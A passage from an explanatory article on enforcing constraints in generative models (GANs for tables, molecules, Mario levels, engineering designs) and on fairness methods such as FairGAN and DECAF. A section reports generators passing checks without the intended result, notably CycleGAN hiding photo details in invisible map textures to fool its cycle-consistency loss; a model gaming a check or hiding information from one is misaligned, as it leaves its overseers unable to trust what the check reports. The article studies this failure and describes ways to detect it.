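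Statisticians have long used similar formulas. Stan's *Constraint Transforms* explains that the modelling software keeps a list of numbers in increasing order by adding the exponential of an unrestricted number at each step. It also warns that computer rounding can put a value exactly on a boundary that the formula excludes. Software for generating artificial tables has adopted the idea too. According to its *In-Depth Usage*, synthyverse replaces the left side of an inequality with its difference from the right side before training. *Constraint Augmented Generation (CAG)* says that SDV usually transforms the data so that a model can learn the rule, and also discards invalid rows.

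In a further experiment, Upreti and Belle kept the new generator but gave the discriminator ordinary rows. Every generated row was still valid by construction, but the KS distance rose from 0.040 to 0.838 on Alchemy and from 0.099 to 0.340 on the taxi table. A formula that always produces valid rows is therefore not enough to make them realistic if the discriminator isn't given the margin.

### Results on tables with small margins

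The table below gives KS distances averaged over ten runs. Both methods produced only valid rows.

| Dataset | $R$ | Constraint layer | Function-symbol grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy, molecules | 30,000 to 7 million | 1.000 | 0.040 |
| tmQM, metal complexes | 23,000 | 1.000 | 0.045 |
| Transition1x, chemical reactions | 810 to 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.065 |
| Taxi, trips in New York | 3.6 to 1,100 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
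| nycflights13, flights | 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.086 |

The constraint layer's figure for taxis averages two rules. The distance was 1.000 for the duration rule, which implies about 0.15 for the payment rule, where $R$ is low. The layer therefore failed on duration but worked fairly well on payments in the same table.

Upreti and Belle used the flight data to test the theory. Before training, they calculated $R$ and recorded their predictions, along with the results that would count against them. They predicted a distance near 1 for the constraint layer and below 0.15 for their own method, and both predictions were correct.

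A developer can get most of the benefit without the new method. When Upreti and Belle replaced the drop-off column with a duration column and trained the ordinary constraint layer on that, the distance on the taxi data fell from 0.574 to 0.134. The new method reached 0.099. Its main advantage is that it can automatically rewrite many linked rules, which is harder to do by hand.

### When clamping works better

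Some margins in real data have many values exactly on the boundary, which a constraint layer can reproduce and softplus can't. If 30% of patients had a single blood test, the haemoglobin margin would be zero in 30% of rows, so the KS distance for softplus output would be at least 0.3 however well the generator learned everything else. Margins that take only a few values, such as whole-number counts, cause a similar problem because a continuous formula also produces values in between.

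Upreti and Belle therefore built a hybrid that chooses a method for each variable. They first train an unconstrained generator briefly. The hybrid generates a variable's margin directly if fewer than 90% of that generator's values fall in the allowed range and no single margin accounts for more than 20% of the real rows. Otherwise it clamps the variable during training. They tested the hybrid on the six tables of Stoian and colleagues, again with no invalid rows from any method:

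| Table | Largest $R$ | Constraint layer | All margins generated directly | Hybrid | Variables not clamped in the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP, steel plates | 1,800 | 0.745 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 4 |
| WiDS, intensive care | 4 | 0.140 | 0.319 | 0.133 | 1 |
| URL, websites | 1 | 0.159 | 0.196 | 0.144 | 1 |
| Heloc, credit lines | 2 | 0.156 | 0.208 | 0.158 | 0 |
| LCLD, loans | 1 | 0.131 | 0.657 | 0.133 | 0 |
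| News, articles | 2 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.297 | 2 |

Generating every margin directly was worse than clamping on five of the six tables, most clearly on loans. The hybrid had three statistically significant wins and three ties, but only the win on steel plates was large. Two of the ties were on credit lines and loans, where the hybrid clamped every variable and so was the same method as the constraint layer. The win on websites is doubtful because a version of the hybrid that clamped everything there scored 0.150, so more than half of the improvement from 0.159 did not come from generating margins directly.

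### How strong is the evidence?

The mathematical argument is sound for linear orderings, and the differences on the five tables with small margins are far too large to be due to chance. But one group designed the method and ran all the comparisons. Upreti and Belle chose the first four tables because each contained a small difference between large numbers. The taxi problem, for instance, arises only because the table stores two absolute times instead of a duration.

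The most extreme results also depend on Upreti and Belle's generator, a small network trained on 1,000 batches of 256 rows, little more than one pass through Alchemy. With a constraint layer on CTGAN and TVAE, the distances on the first four tables were between 0.35 and 0.67, which is still poor but well short of complete collapse. On two of the tables, the distances were identical with and without the layer, so there the layer had hidden the violations but hadn't caused the poor margins. When Upreti and Belle trained CTGAN and TVAE in the new coordinates, the distances fell to between 0.06 and 0.14, which suggests that the remedy is not specific to their own network.

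They also had to correct the code released by Stoian and colleagues. The elimination step kept a leftover term when a column's weights cancelled out. The step used for strict inequalities was so small that it was lost in rounding, and the layer appeared to produce no valid rows. The corrections restored the layer's guarantee, so they favour the rival method, although independent replication would still be useful. For the tables with small margins, the reference sample came from the same rows used in training, so the scores don't test how well either method generalises. The new method also covers only linear rules that don't use "or".

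Research on other generators also suggests that corrected outputs can be valid but unrealistic. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) says that diffusion methods that project outputs onto the allowed set do not sample the true constrained distribution and can produce outputs unlike any in the data. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (2025) warns that projection at an early, noisy stage can distort what the model has learned. Both papers describe corrections repeated throughout generation, so they are only indirect evidence about GANs with a constraint layer.

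### What constraints cost in variety

If all the real data already satisfy a rule, enforcing it need not reduce variety. Any loss comes from how a developer enforces the rule. The smallest measured loss from penalties was a drop of about 4% in the average difference between *Super Mario Bros.* levels. The largest occurred when Upreti and Belle raised LTN-GAN's penalty weight quickly and the model lost most of its coverage of the grid.

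Clamping can reduce variety by merging many different rows into a few on the boundary. For hard constraints, Upreti and Belle measured coverage, here meaning the share of real rows with a generated row nearby. A generator that repeats a few realistic rows has low coverage.

| Dataset | Coverage with the constraint layer | Coverage with function-symbol grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | 0.619 | 0.636 |
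| tmQM | 0.752 | 0.735 |
| Transition1x | 0.050 | 0.203 |
| Taxi | 0.052 | 0.704 |

On Alchemy and tmQM, the constraint layer lost the whole distribution of the margin but barely changed coverage, so a developer who relied on coverage would have missed the failure. On the taxi table, coverage was very low, but the lost durations can't be the direct cause, since they move each row by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation. The generator must have gone wrong in other columns as well, perhaps because training through the layer was unstable. The comparison also leaves out the unconstrained GAN, so it shows which of the two methods preserves more variety but not how much either one loses.

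## What if a rule can be tested but not written as a formula?

The semantic loss and the constraint layer both need the rule as a formula, which is impractical for some rules, such as requiring that the player can cross a *Super Mario Bros.* level from left to right. If a route could pass through any of the 14 rows in each of the 28 columns, there would be about 10<sup>32</sup> routes, and the formula would also have to describe how far Mario can jump. The usual test is to run an A* agent, a program that plays the level by trying sequences of moves. It always extends the sequence that it estimates will give the shortest route to the goal, and stops when it reaches the goal or has no sequences left to try.

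A developer can use such a test to discard bad levels, search for good ones, train a second network to imitate the test, or reward the generator. Levels that fail can also serve as training examples.

### Discarding the failures

Rejection sampling draws outputs until one passes the test. If a share $p$ of outputs passes, this takes $1/p$ draws on average. Di Liello and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on 123 samples from mario-1-3, a difficult level, and 9.8% of the levels it generated were playable. Getting a playable level therefore takes about 10 draws on average, or 0.4 seconds at 40 milliseconds each, plus the time for 10 tests. But the first 10 levels all fail in 36% of cases, and a developer who wants a 99% chance of a playable level has to allow for 45 draws.

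Every level that is kept has passed the test, so the guarantee is as strong as that of a constraint layer. Rejection also doesn't change the relative probabilities of playable levels, so if one was twice as likely as another before, it still is. But kinds of level that usually fail become rarer.

The method fails when almost no samples pass. If one level in a million passed, the GAN would need 11 hours to generate enough levels for one success, and the agent would have to play them all. Stoian and Giunchiglia ran into this problem with their table of house sales.

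Some tests are also too slow to run on every output, such as a simulation of a car crash. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023) replaced the test with a classifier trained on valid and invalid examples. In two problems with points in a plane, filtering an ordinary GAN's outputs with this classifier cut the share that were invalid from 8.3% to 0.05% in one and from 4.4% to 0.04% in the other. The remaining invalid outputs are ones the classifier wrongly accepted, so this filter can't guarantee valid outputs as the original test could.

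Each attempt now needs one call to the generator and one to the classifier, so an accepted output takes $2/p$ calls on average. Only 6.07% of the hulls from one ship-design GAN were valid, so each accepted hull takes about 33 calls on average, and one in a thousand takes 222 or more.

### Searching the generator's inputs

Rejection learns nothing from its failures, because each new noise vector is independent of the last. Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, used a search instead. (The latent space is the set of all possible noise vectors.) Their search method, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), repeats three steps:

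1. Draw a group of noise vectors from a bell-curve distribution.
2. Generate a level from each vector, let the agent play it, and give it a score.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the vectors with the best scores, and widen it in the directions that brought improvement.

The search needs no gradient, so any program can compute the score. The generator's weights don't change. A graded score, such as how far the agent gets before it is stuck, helps because a yes-or-no score is the same for every unplayable level and can't guide the search until it finds a playable one.

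A search can find only levels the generator can produce, and it improves only what the score measures. *A Novel CNet-assisted Evolutionary Level Repairer* (2020) notes that levels from this method can still contain broken pipes. The agent can often jump over a broken pipe as easily as an intact one, so a playability score often does not penalize broken pipes.

### Imitating the test with a network

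Training the generator itself requires a gradient, which the agent's verdict doesn't supply. Di Liello and colleagues therefore used the agent's recorded routes to train a second network, which predicts whether the player can reach each tile of a level from the left edge. They then applied the semantic loss to these predictions instead of to the tiles. This makes it possible to express playability as a short formula, for example that at least one tile in the last column is reachable. The gradient passes from the formula back through the predictor and the tiles to the generator.

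This kind of formula treats the predictions as independent, which they are not. Suppose the predictor gives each of the 14 tiles in the last column a 10% chance of being reachable. The formula then gives the level a 77% chance of being playable, although a single gap too wide to jump would cut off all 14 tiles.

The predictor also makes mistakes. The generator can lower its loss by making levels more playable, but also by producing arrangements of tiles that the predictor wrongly accepts. Di Liello and colleagues checked the finished levels by having the real agent play them, so any level that the predictor wrongly accepted counts as a failure in the scores below.

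### Which method is fastest?

The table compares the three methods that Di Liello and colleagues tested. Each figure is based on 1,000 generated levels. CAN is their Constrained Adversarial Network, here trained with the predictor. The last column is calculated from the others and assumes that the developer starts again after each failure.

| Method | Playable, mario-1-3 | Playable, mario-3-3 | Time per level | Average time per playable level, mario-1-3 |
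|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 9.8% | 13.0% | 40 ms | 0.4 s and 10 tests |
| GAN with search | 65.9% | 64.2% | 22 min | 33 min |
| CAN | 71.6% | 62.3% | 40 ms | 0.06 s and 1.4 tests |

The search and the CAN produced playable levels about equally often. Chance alone could explain the two-point gap on mario-3-3. The gap of nearly six points on mario-1-3 is too large to be chance alone, but it may lie within the variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't include for this experiment. The two methods clearly differ in speed, as the CAN generates a level more than 30,000 times as fast.

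The comparison leaves out rejection sampling from the ordinary GAN, which would have done better than the search. Each search runs the agent many times in 22 minutes, so 10 tests should take much less time. Search makes more sense when playable levels are extremely rare, or when the developer wants the highest-scoring level rather than any level that passes.

The CAN's advantage over rejection is smaller and depends on how long a test takes. If a test takes one second, the ordinary GAN needs about 10.6 seconds to produce a playable level and the CAN needs about 1.5. The CAN took 19 minutes longer to train, so it saves time overall only after about 125 levels, not counting the time spent training the predictor. The shorter delay may be worth the extra training even before then in a game that creates levels while the player waits, but rejection is simpler for a designer who needs 50 levels.

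All three methods can be combined. A developer can search the inputs of a CAN, or discard the 28.4% of its levels that fail. It is less clear how varied these levels are. Di Liello and colleagues saw no loss of quality compared with the ordinary GAN, but the main paper gives no measure of variety or novelty for this experiment. A generator trained on only 123 overlapping samples from one map could score well by producing levels similar to those samples.

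### Rewarding the generator

Chemistry has a similar kind of test. RDKit, a free chemistry program, can tell whether a description of a molecule makes chemical sense and estimate properties such as solubility. Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2017), in *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models*, used its scores to train a generator that writes molecules as text, one character at a time. In this notation, "CCO" is ethanol. The reward for a finished string $Y$ is

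$$R(Y) = \lambda D(Y) + (1-\lambda)\,O(Y)$$

where $D(Y)$ is the discriminator's score, $O(Y)$ is the chemical score and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5.

Choosing a character is a discrete step, so no gradient can pass from the reward to the generator's weights, and ORGAN uses reinforcement learning to train the generator. The generator writes a string, and training makes each choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. To judge a choice in the middle of a string, ORGAN has the generator complete the string several times and averages the rewards. Training uses only the chemistry program's output, so the program can remain a black box.

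The same network trained only to imitate real molecules produced 75.9% valid strings. ORGAN reached 94.7% with a reward for solubility and 96.1% with rewards for three chemical properties in turn.

The discriminator's part of the reward keeps the molecules similar to real ones. When Guimaraes and colleagues removed it, the average solubility score rose from 0.55 to 0.78, but the generator tended to write valid but trivial strings such as "N" and "CCCCCC". The second is hexane, which hardly dissolves in water, so the score seems to be a poor measure of solubility.

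A reward can also lead a generator to repeat one good answer. ORGAN counters this by dividing the reward for a repeated molecule by the number of copies. If the discriminator's score is 0.4 and the chemical score is 0.8, with equal weights, a molecule that appears once gets a reward of 0.6, while one that appears three times gets 0.2 per copy.

In *MolGAN*, De Cao and Kipf (2018) generated molecules of up to nine atoms as graphs, producing all the atoms and bonds at once. ORGAN's form of reinforcement learning worked poorly for this because the number of possible graphs is so large. They trained a reward network to imitate RDKit's scores, with invalid molecules scoring zero, and used its gradient to train the generator. The reward network was too inaccurate at first to train the generator well, so they used it only in the second half of training.

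When De Cao and Kipf rewarded MolGAN for three properties at once, 97.4% of its molecules were valid, but only 2.4% of the valid ones were unique. In a sample of 6,400, that is about 150 different molecules. ORGAN's molecules were 97.2% unique in the corresponding test. De Cao and Kipf suggest that MolGAN's size limit may explain the difference, since fewer small molecules exist. But the database they drew their training data from contains 133,885 molecules within that limit, so a lack of possible molecules can't explain why MolGAN produced only about 150.

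The reward is not the only cause of the low variety, because MolGAN produced few distinct molecules even without it. With no reward, 87.7% of the molecules were valid and 2.9% of those were unique. When the reward replaced the adversarial loss in the second half of training, 99.8% were valid and 2.3% of those were unique. The exact uniqueness figures mean little, because De Cao and Kipf stopped training whenever uniqueness fell to 2%. When they rewarded only validity and trained on the full database, uniqueness reached 10.4%, with 98.1% of molecules valid. They attribute the low variety to a training objective in which neither the adversarial loss nor the reward encourages different outputs.

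### Training on invalid examples

An ordinary GAN trains only on valid examples, so it has to infer the limits of the allowed set from those alone. In many fields, invalid examples are easy to get. Engineers often build a dataset by generating random designs and discarding those that fail a test, and the discarded designs are examples of what the GAN should avoid.

To use them, a developer changes what the discriminator has to tell apart. Let $p_{\text{inv}}$ be the distribution of invalid examples. In what Regenwetter and colleagues call discriminator overloading, an existing method, the discriminator puts invalid examples in the same class as generated ones. Its ideal score becomes

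$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + \lambda\, p_g(x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{inv}}(x)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. An invalid output now gets a low score even if the generator has never produced it before.

Regenwetter and colleagues instead give the discriminator three classes: valid data, generated outputs and invalid examples. For each class $c$, its ideal score is

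$$D_c(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x) + p_{\text{inv}}(x)}$$

and the generator tries to raise the score for valid data. The discriminator must now also learn how generated outputs differ from invalid ones, which gives it a more precise idea of the boundary.

If no example can be both valid and invalid, the ideal generator still reproduces the valid data exactly. A real discriminator blurs the boundary, however, and gives low scores to valid outputs close to it. The generator then retreats to safe regions and loses variety. To counter this, Regenwetter and colleagues add a loss that grows when the outputs in a batch are alike:

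$$L_{\text{div}} = -\frac{1}{B}\log\det S$$

$B$ is the number of outputs in the batch, and $S$ is a table of the similarity between each pair of outputs. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.1, the loss is 0.005. At 0.9 it is 0.83, and for identical outputs it is infinite.

Their largest experiment used structures such as brackets and beams, drawn as images that show where to put material. A valid structure is a single connected piece. A simple program can find loose material, but connectedness, like playability, depends on routes through the whole image. The training set had 32,436 valid structures. Most of the invalid examples were either valid structures with small loose patches added artificially or failed outputs of an ordinary GAN. The results are averages over six training runs.

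| Discriminator | Source of invalid examples | Invalid structures | Loose material (share of pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 32.8% | 0.20% |
| Overloaded | artificial patches | 28.2% | 0.30% |
| Overloaded | failed GAN outputs | 15.5% | 0.22% |
| Three classes | artificial patches | 17.6% | 0.28% |
| Three classes | failed GAN outputs | 14.8% | 0.11% |

The source of the invalid examples mattered as much as the method. Invalid structures generated by the GAN are closer to valid ones than artificial examples are, so they show the boundary more precisely. With artificial patches, the three-class version made fewer invalid structures, but the average amount of loose material rose. The remaining invalid structures must therefore have been worse, with about 1.6% of their pixels loose instead of 0.6%, perhaps because the artificial patches were all small and the generator learned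 to avoid only small ones.

Overloading also caused severe mode collapse in some runs. In one batch of 32 structures, nearly all were variants of a handful of shapes.

Rejection would again have been a strong alternative, because the test takes little compute and the ordinary GAN needs only 1.5 draws for each connected structure. The best three-class version needs 1.2. Training on invalid examples is more useful when the test takes a lot of compute, or when a developer has a collection of failures but no test.

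Regenwetter and colleagues also tested both methods on 12 smaller engineering tasks. Both produced significantly fewer invalid designs than an ordinary GAN in eight of them. For a car body that had to pass a side-impact test, the invalid share fell from 4.8% to 1.9% with overloading and to 3.8% with three classes. Of the two methods, overloading more often produced fewer invalid designs, while the three-class version gave more variety.

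The ship hulls were the hardest task and improved least. Training with 20,000 invalid examples reduced the share of invalid hulls only from 94.0% to 92.1%. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that an ordinary GAN with rejection takes 33 times as long to produce a hull as a generator trained on invalid examples. But that generator also needs rejection, because nearly all its hulls are invalid. Counted the same way, it would need about 25 calls per accepted hull, compared with 33 for the ordinary GAN.

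*Learning from Invalid Data*, an earlier version of this work by Giannone, Regenwetter and colleagues, used separate estimates of how valid, invalid and generated examples differ instead of one three-class discriminator. Its clearest success was on a task with stacks of three blocks. The blocks had to touch without overlapping, and the stack had to balance. An ordinary GAN met both conditions in 3.3% of stacks, and training with invalid stacks raised this to 36.0%. The share with properly connected blocks rose from 5% to 41%, while the share that balanced fell from 83% to 70%.

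Giannone and colleagues conclude that invalid examples help only with the constraints those examples violate. When all the invalid stacks were disconnected, only 3.8% of the generated stacks balanced. That test exaggerates the problem, because the examples labelled valid included stacks that would topple. In their own test on connected structures, about half the generated structures had loose material with or without invalid examples, although adding invalid examples reduced the error in the total amount of material from 10.4% to 8.8%.

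### Passing a check without the intended result

A generator rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it in a way the developer didn't intend. Hexane passed the solubility check, and an empty, flat Mario level would pass the A* agent's test. When the check is a neural network, the generator can also exploit the network's errors, which can be invisible to people.

The best-documented case involves CycleGAN's cycle-consistency term, which is low when translating an image into another kind and back reproduces the original. In this case, $F$ turns an aerial photograph into a street map, and $B$ turns the map back into a photograph. A low value is supposed to mean that the map shows what was in the photograph.

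A faithful map can't pass this check, because it doesn't record details such as the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so $B$ can't reliably recover these details from it. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and found that the reconstructed photographs were nearly perfect anyway. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof exactly, although the map showed that area as plain grey.

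The map contained the information in a form too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they found a fine texture, absent from real maps, in areas that had looked uniform. $F$ had learned to encode the photograph's details in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, and $B$ had learned to decode them, which kept the cycle-consistency term low. The adversarial term was also low because the map still looked realistic to the discriminator.

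Several experiments support this explanation. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for anyone to notice, ruined the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a compressed JPEG file. Noise that varied smoothly across the image did little harm, so $B$ was relying on the fine texture and hardly at all on the visible map. Chu and colleagues also added a tree to each of two copies of a photograph, in a different place each time, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $B$ produced a photograph with both trees.

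They could even start from almost any map and, with changes too small to see, make $B$ produce a photograph of their choice. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and an attacker usually has to construct them against a network that has finished training. In CycleGAN, however, the two generators train together to reduce the same loss, and as training went on, smaller changes were enough to control $B$.

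Chu and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen whenever a loss passes one network's output through another. The reward network in MolGAN and the reachability predictor for Mario levels are both used this way. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the details it can't show, so that they don't have to be hidden in the picture. A developer can also compress the map before translating it back. If the reconstruction is then much worse, the low loss came from a hidden signal and is little evidence that the map is right.

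## Can fairness and safety requirements be imposed?

A developer can hold a generator to an ethical requirement only if a person or program can test whether the generator meets it. "Be fair" and "be safe" name no test. In practice, such requirements take three forms:

- A quota applies to the whole distribution. For example, a bank may want its artificial loan records to have the same approval rate for men and women.
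- A ban applies to every single output. For example, an image generator must never produce a nude picture.
- A judgement about use depends on what people do with an output. A doctor may safely use a GAN-translated brain scan to train another model but not to diagnose a patient, although the file is the same in both cases.

Training can enforce a quota or a ban, at least approximately, but not a judgement about which uses are acceptable, because the output is the same whether its use is acceptable or not.

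### A quota worked through

Suppose a bank has 500 loan applications from each of two groups, and approved 50% of those from group A and 30% of those from group B. It wants artificial data with equal approval rates, so it decides to delete records before training.

Group A has 250 approved and 250 refused applications. To lower its approval rate to 30%, the bank can keep $k$ approved records, where $k/(k+250) = 0.3$. This gives $k = 107$, so the bank has to delete 143 approved records. All of them may be accurate, and a checker that reads one record at a time cannot identify which to delete, so the bank has to pick them at random.

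There are other ways to meet the same quota:

| Method | Records affected | Size of A and B afterwards | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete approved records from A | 143 deleted | 357 and 500 | 30% |
| Delete refused records from B | 200 deleted | 500 and 300 | 50% |
| Change decisions in both groups | 100 falsified | 500 and 500 | 40% |

Both kinds of deletion change the relative sizes of the groups, which would break a second quota on group size. Changing decisions preserves those sizes but puts false records in the table.

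### Bias in generated faces

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one by searching for a StyleGAN input that produces a face matching the photograph when shrunk to the same size. At the largest scale tested, each pixel of the photograph becomes 4,096 pixels, so many different faces pass this check. The sharp face is therefore consistent with the photograph but may look nothing like the person in it. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) reports that a tool based on PULSE tended to produce a white face whatever the person's race.

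Menon and colleagues noticed the bias toward white faces themselves and tested several explanations. Neither searching a different region of StyleGAN's inputs nor starting from many random points made a difference. The search found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic faces, so failed searches could not explain the bias. The researchers concluded that it probably came from StyleGAN, and cited a count in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black.

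In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) tested whether GANs worsen an existing imbalance. They trained two GANs on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at American universities and asked online workers to classify the faces.

| | Real photographs | DCGAN | ProGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly feminine features | 20% | 6.7% | no significant drop |
| Non-white skin colour | 24% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

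DCGAN is a simple, early design, and ProGAN (the Progressive GAN from the bedroom comparison) is a later one that produces better images. The published significance levels for DCGAN imply that the workers classified only 50 real photographs, so the true share of non-white professors could be between about 12% and 36%. DCGAN's 1.3% is far below that range, but ProGAN's 11.3% is close to its lower end. On these counts, the ProGAN result has a p-value of about 0.014, which is weaker evidence than the paper's 0.001.

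### Is the data or the method at fault?

Maluleke and colleagues trained a newer network, StyleGAN2-ADA, on sets of 12,000 faces that were 20%, 50% or 80% Black and otherwise white. In each case, the generated faces had the same mix as the training faces, within sampling error. This suggests that the imbalance comes from the data. In their sample of FFHQ, a standard collection of face photographs on which PULSE's StyleGAN was trained, 69% of the faces were white and 4% were Black.

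Developers rarely show a GAN's raw output. They usually apply truncation, which moves the generator's internal description of each face towards the average face. At a setting of 0.5, which halves the distance to the average, raters preferred the truncated faces in 58.7% of comparisons, but the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4% to zero.

A simplified calculation shows why the effect is so strong. Suppose a single bell-curve feature determines how annotators perceive a face's race, and the top 4% of values, those more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average, belong to Black faces. If truncation halves every value's distance from the average, only faces that started more than 3.5 standard deviations above it stay in that range, and just 0.02% of faces do. Truncation also made white faces rarer in the generator trained on 80% Black faces, so the effect doesn't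 depend on which group is the minority.

Other researchers attribute more of the bias to the networks themselves. Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, found that GANs may favour certain groups during training. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) reports strong correlations with colour and brightness in StyleGAN3's discriminator, and evidence that imbalanced data does not fully explain the model's bias.

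These findings can all be true of different networks. A GAN that loses variety tends to lose rare groups first, and the adversarial objective does little to prevent this. If a generator leaves out a group that makes up 4% of the data and is otherwise perfect, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the data is only 0.014, or 2% of the maximum. StyleGAN2-ADA seems to avoid this failure until a developer applies truncation.

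Kenfack and colleagues propose giving the GAN each example's group as an extra input, so that a user can request equal numbers from each group. The images of each group won't necessarily be equally good, however. In the study by Maluleke and colleagues, the best images of faces of each race tended to come from generators trained on many faces of that race. Raters also preferred real photographs of white people to real photographs of Black people 55.2% of the time, so part of the measured difference in quality comes from the raters or the photographs.

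### A discriminator that guesses the protected attribute

In a table, equal numbers are not enough, because a model trained on the table can learn to treat the groups differently. Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, addressed this with a second discriminator. The generator receives a noise vector and a protected attribute $s$, such as gender, and produces the other columns $x$ and a decision $y$. One discriminator compares complete rows with real ones. The other sees only the generated $x$ and $y$ and tries to guess $s$. The generator tries to fool both, and if both discriminators are ideal it minimises, apart from a constant,

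$$2\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{data}}(x,y,s),\, p_g(x,y,s)\big) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_g(x,y \mid s{=}1),\, p_g(x,y \mid s{=}0)\big)$$

The first term is zero when the generated table matches the real one, and the second is zero when the two groups have identical distributions. If the groups differ in the real table, the two terms cannot both be zero, so the developer sets the compromise by choosing $\lambda$. For a table with two equal groups and only an approval column, the ideal generator shrinks the gap in approval rates by a factor of roughly $1 + 4\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the bank's approval rates of 50% and 30% would become about 42% and 38%. As with the semantic loss, no finite weight removes the gap entirely.

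Xu and Zhang tested this on Adult, a table of census data on 48,842 people, with gender as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the decision. In the real table, the share of men with a high income was 19.9 percentage points higher than the share of women. In the data FairGAN generated with $\lambda = 1$, the gap was 4.1 points.

A much simpler method, generating rows without gender and then assigning gender at random, did even better on this measure, with a gap of only 0.25 points. But the other columns still contain clues to gender. When Xu and Zhang trained a classifier on such rows and applied it to real people, without giving it their gender, the gap was 15.8 points, close to the 17.8 points for a classifier trained on real data. A classifier trained on FairGAN's rows had a gap of 4.6 points. Random assignment would therefore have looked better than FairGAN in a test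 of the artificial table alone.

FairGAN's rows reduced the classifier's accuracy on real people from 84.7% to 82.2%. The loss is larger than it looks, because always predicting a low income is right about 76% of the time. The gap also varied a lot between the five generated tables, averaging 4.6 points with a standard deviation of 4.2. The second discriminator left some clues to gender in FairGAN's rows, since a separate classifier predicted gender from them with an average error of 39%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

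The method can also conflict with ordinary validity rules. Its second term pushes every column, not just the decision, to have the same distribution in both groups. In a hospital table with sex as the protected attribute, it would reward the generator for giving pregnancy codes to men as often as to women.

### Cutting causal links

van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, give the developer more control over what changes. Their method needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each column to the columns it directly influences. The graph might say that gender influences occupation, and that both influence income. Each column has its own small generator, which receives a random number and the values of the columns with arrows pointing to it. The generators run in the order of the arrows, and a single discriminator judges the finished row.

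Debiasing happens after training. To cut the arrow from gender to income, the program gives the income generator a randomly drawn gender instead of the person's own. The row keeps the original gender, and every other column is generated as before. Different definitions of fairness require different cuts:

- Fairness through unawareness cuts only the direct link between gender and income.
- Conditional fairness also cuts indirect links, except those through factors the developer accepts as legitimate, such as the course a student applied for.
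- Demographic parity requires equal rates overall, so it cuts every link that carries information about gender into the decision.

A developer can produce a different table for each definition of fairness without retraining. If the graph is right in the relevant respects, the best possible classifier trained on the table will satisfy the chosen definition when applied to real people. This may not hold for an actual generator or classifier.

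*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) tested the same cuts on nine generators in 2,520 runs. The table compares the original results on Adult with this paper's averages for four causal GANs. The gap is the difference between groups in how often a classifier predicts a high income for real people. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so guessing would score 0.5.

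| Links cut | Gap, van Breugel and colleagues | AUC | Gap, Golob and colleagues | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 0.781 | 0.164 | 0.770 |
| Direct link only | 0.054 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.762 |
| All but those through accepted factors | 0.039 | 0.769 | 0.036 | 0.612 |
| All | 0.001 | 0.672 | 0.018 | 0.535 |

Both studies found that cutting more links reduces the gap, but their results differ on the size of the trade-off and on how much the direct link matters. Golob and colleagues drew their own graph, and in some runs protected race and national origin as well as gender, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The difference still suggests that the results depend heavily on the graph.

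In the later study, cutting every link left a classifier that could barely tell high earners from low earners. It treated the groups almost equally because its predictions had little to do with income. A classifier that refuses everybody has no gap between groups, so a small gap means little without a measure of accuracy. One likely reason for the lost accuracy is that cutting a link makes a generator work with combinations of values it never saw in training.

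The original paper also compared DECAF with FairGAN and measured a gap of 0.097 for FairGAN, about twice what Xu and Zhang had measured with different classifiers. DECAF now looks dated as a generator, because Golob and colleagues found that its tables matched real data across pairs of columns much less closely than those of a diffusion model with the same causal structure.

Fairness doesn't always reduce accuracy. In another experiment, van Breugel and colleagues added discrimination to a table of credit decisions by changing some approvals for one ethnic group to refusals. They then trained DECAF on the altered table. Removing the added link between ethnicity and approval made its synthetic data more useful for predicting the original decisions. On Adult, by contrast, the test data contain the same gap that the method is meant to remove, so a fairer classifier gets a lower score.

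A bank could instead correct the classifier's predictions. In tests with a different generator, Golob and colleagues found that one such correction left a gap of 0.023 on COMPAS, a table for predicting reoffending, compared with 0.148 for cutting every link. But almost every classifier in that comparison was about as accurate as always giving the most common answer, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better. Their main argument for changing the generator is that anyone who downloads the table can skip a later correction, whereas the cuts are already part of the data.

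### Keeping out banned content

A ban on content such as nudity can be checked one output at a time, like the haemoglobin rule, but nobody can write it as a formula about pixels. The developer needs a classifier to detect violations, and the classifier's errors limit what the developer can promise. The developer can use the classifier to clean the training data, change the finished generator or screen outputs.

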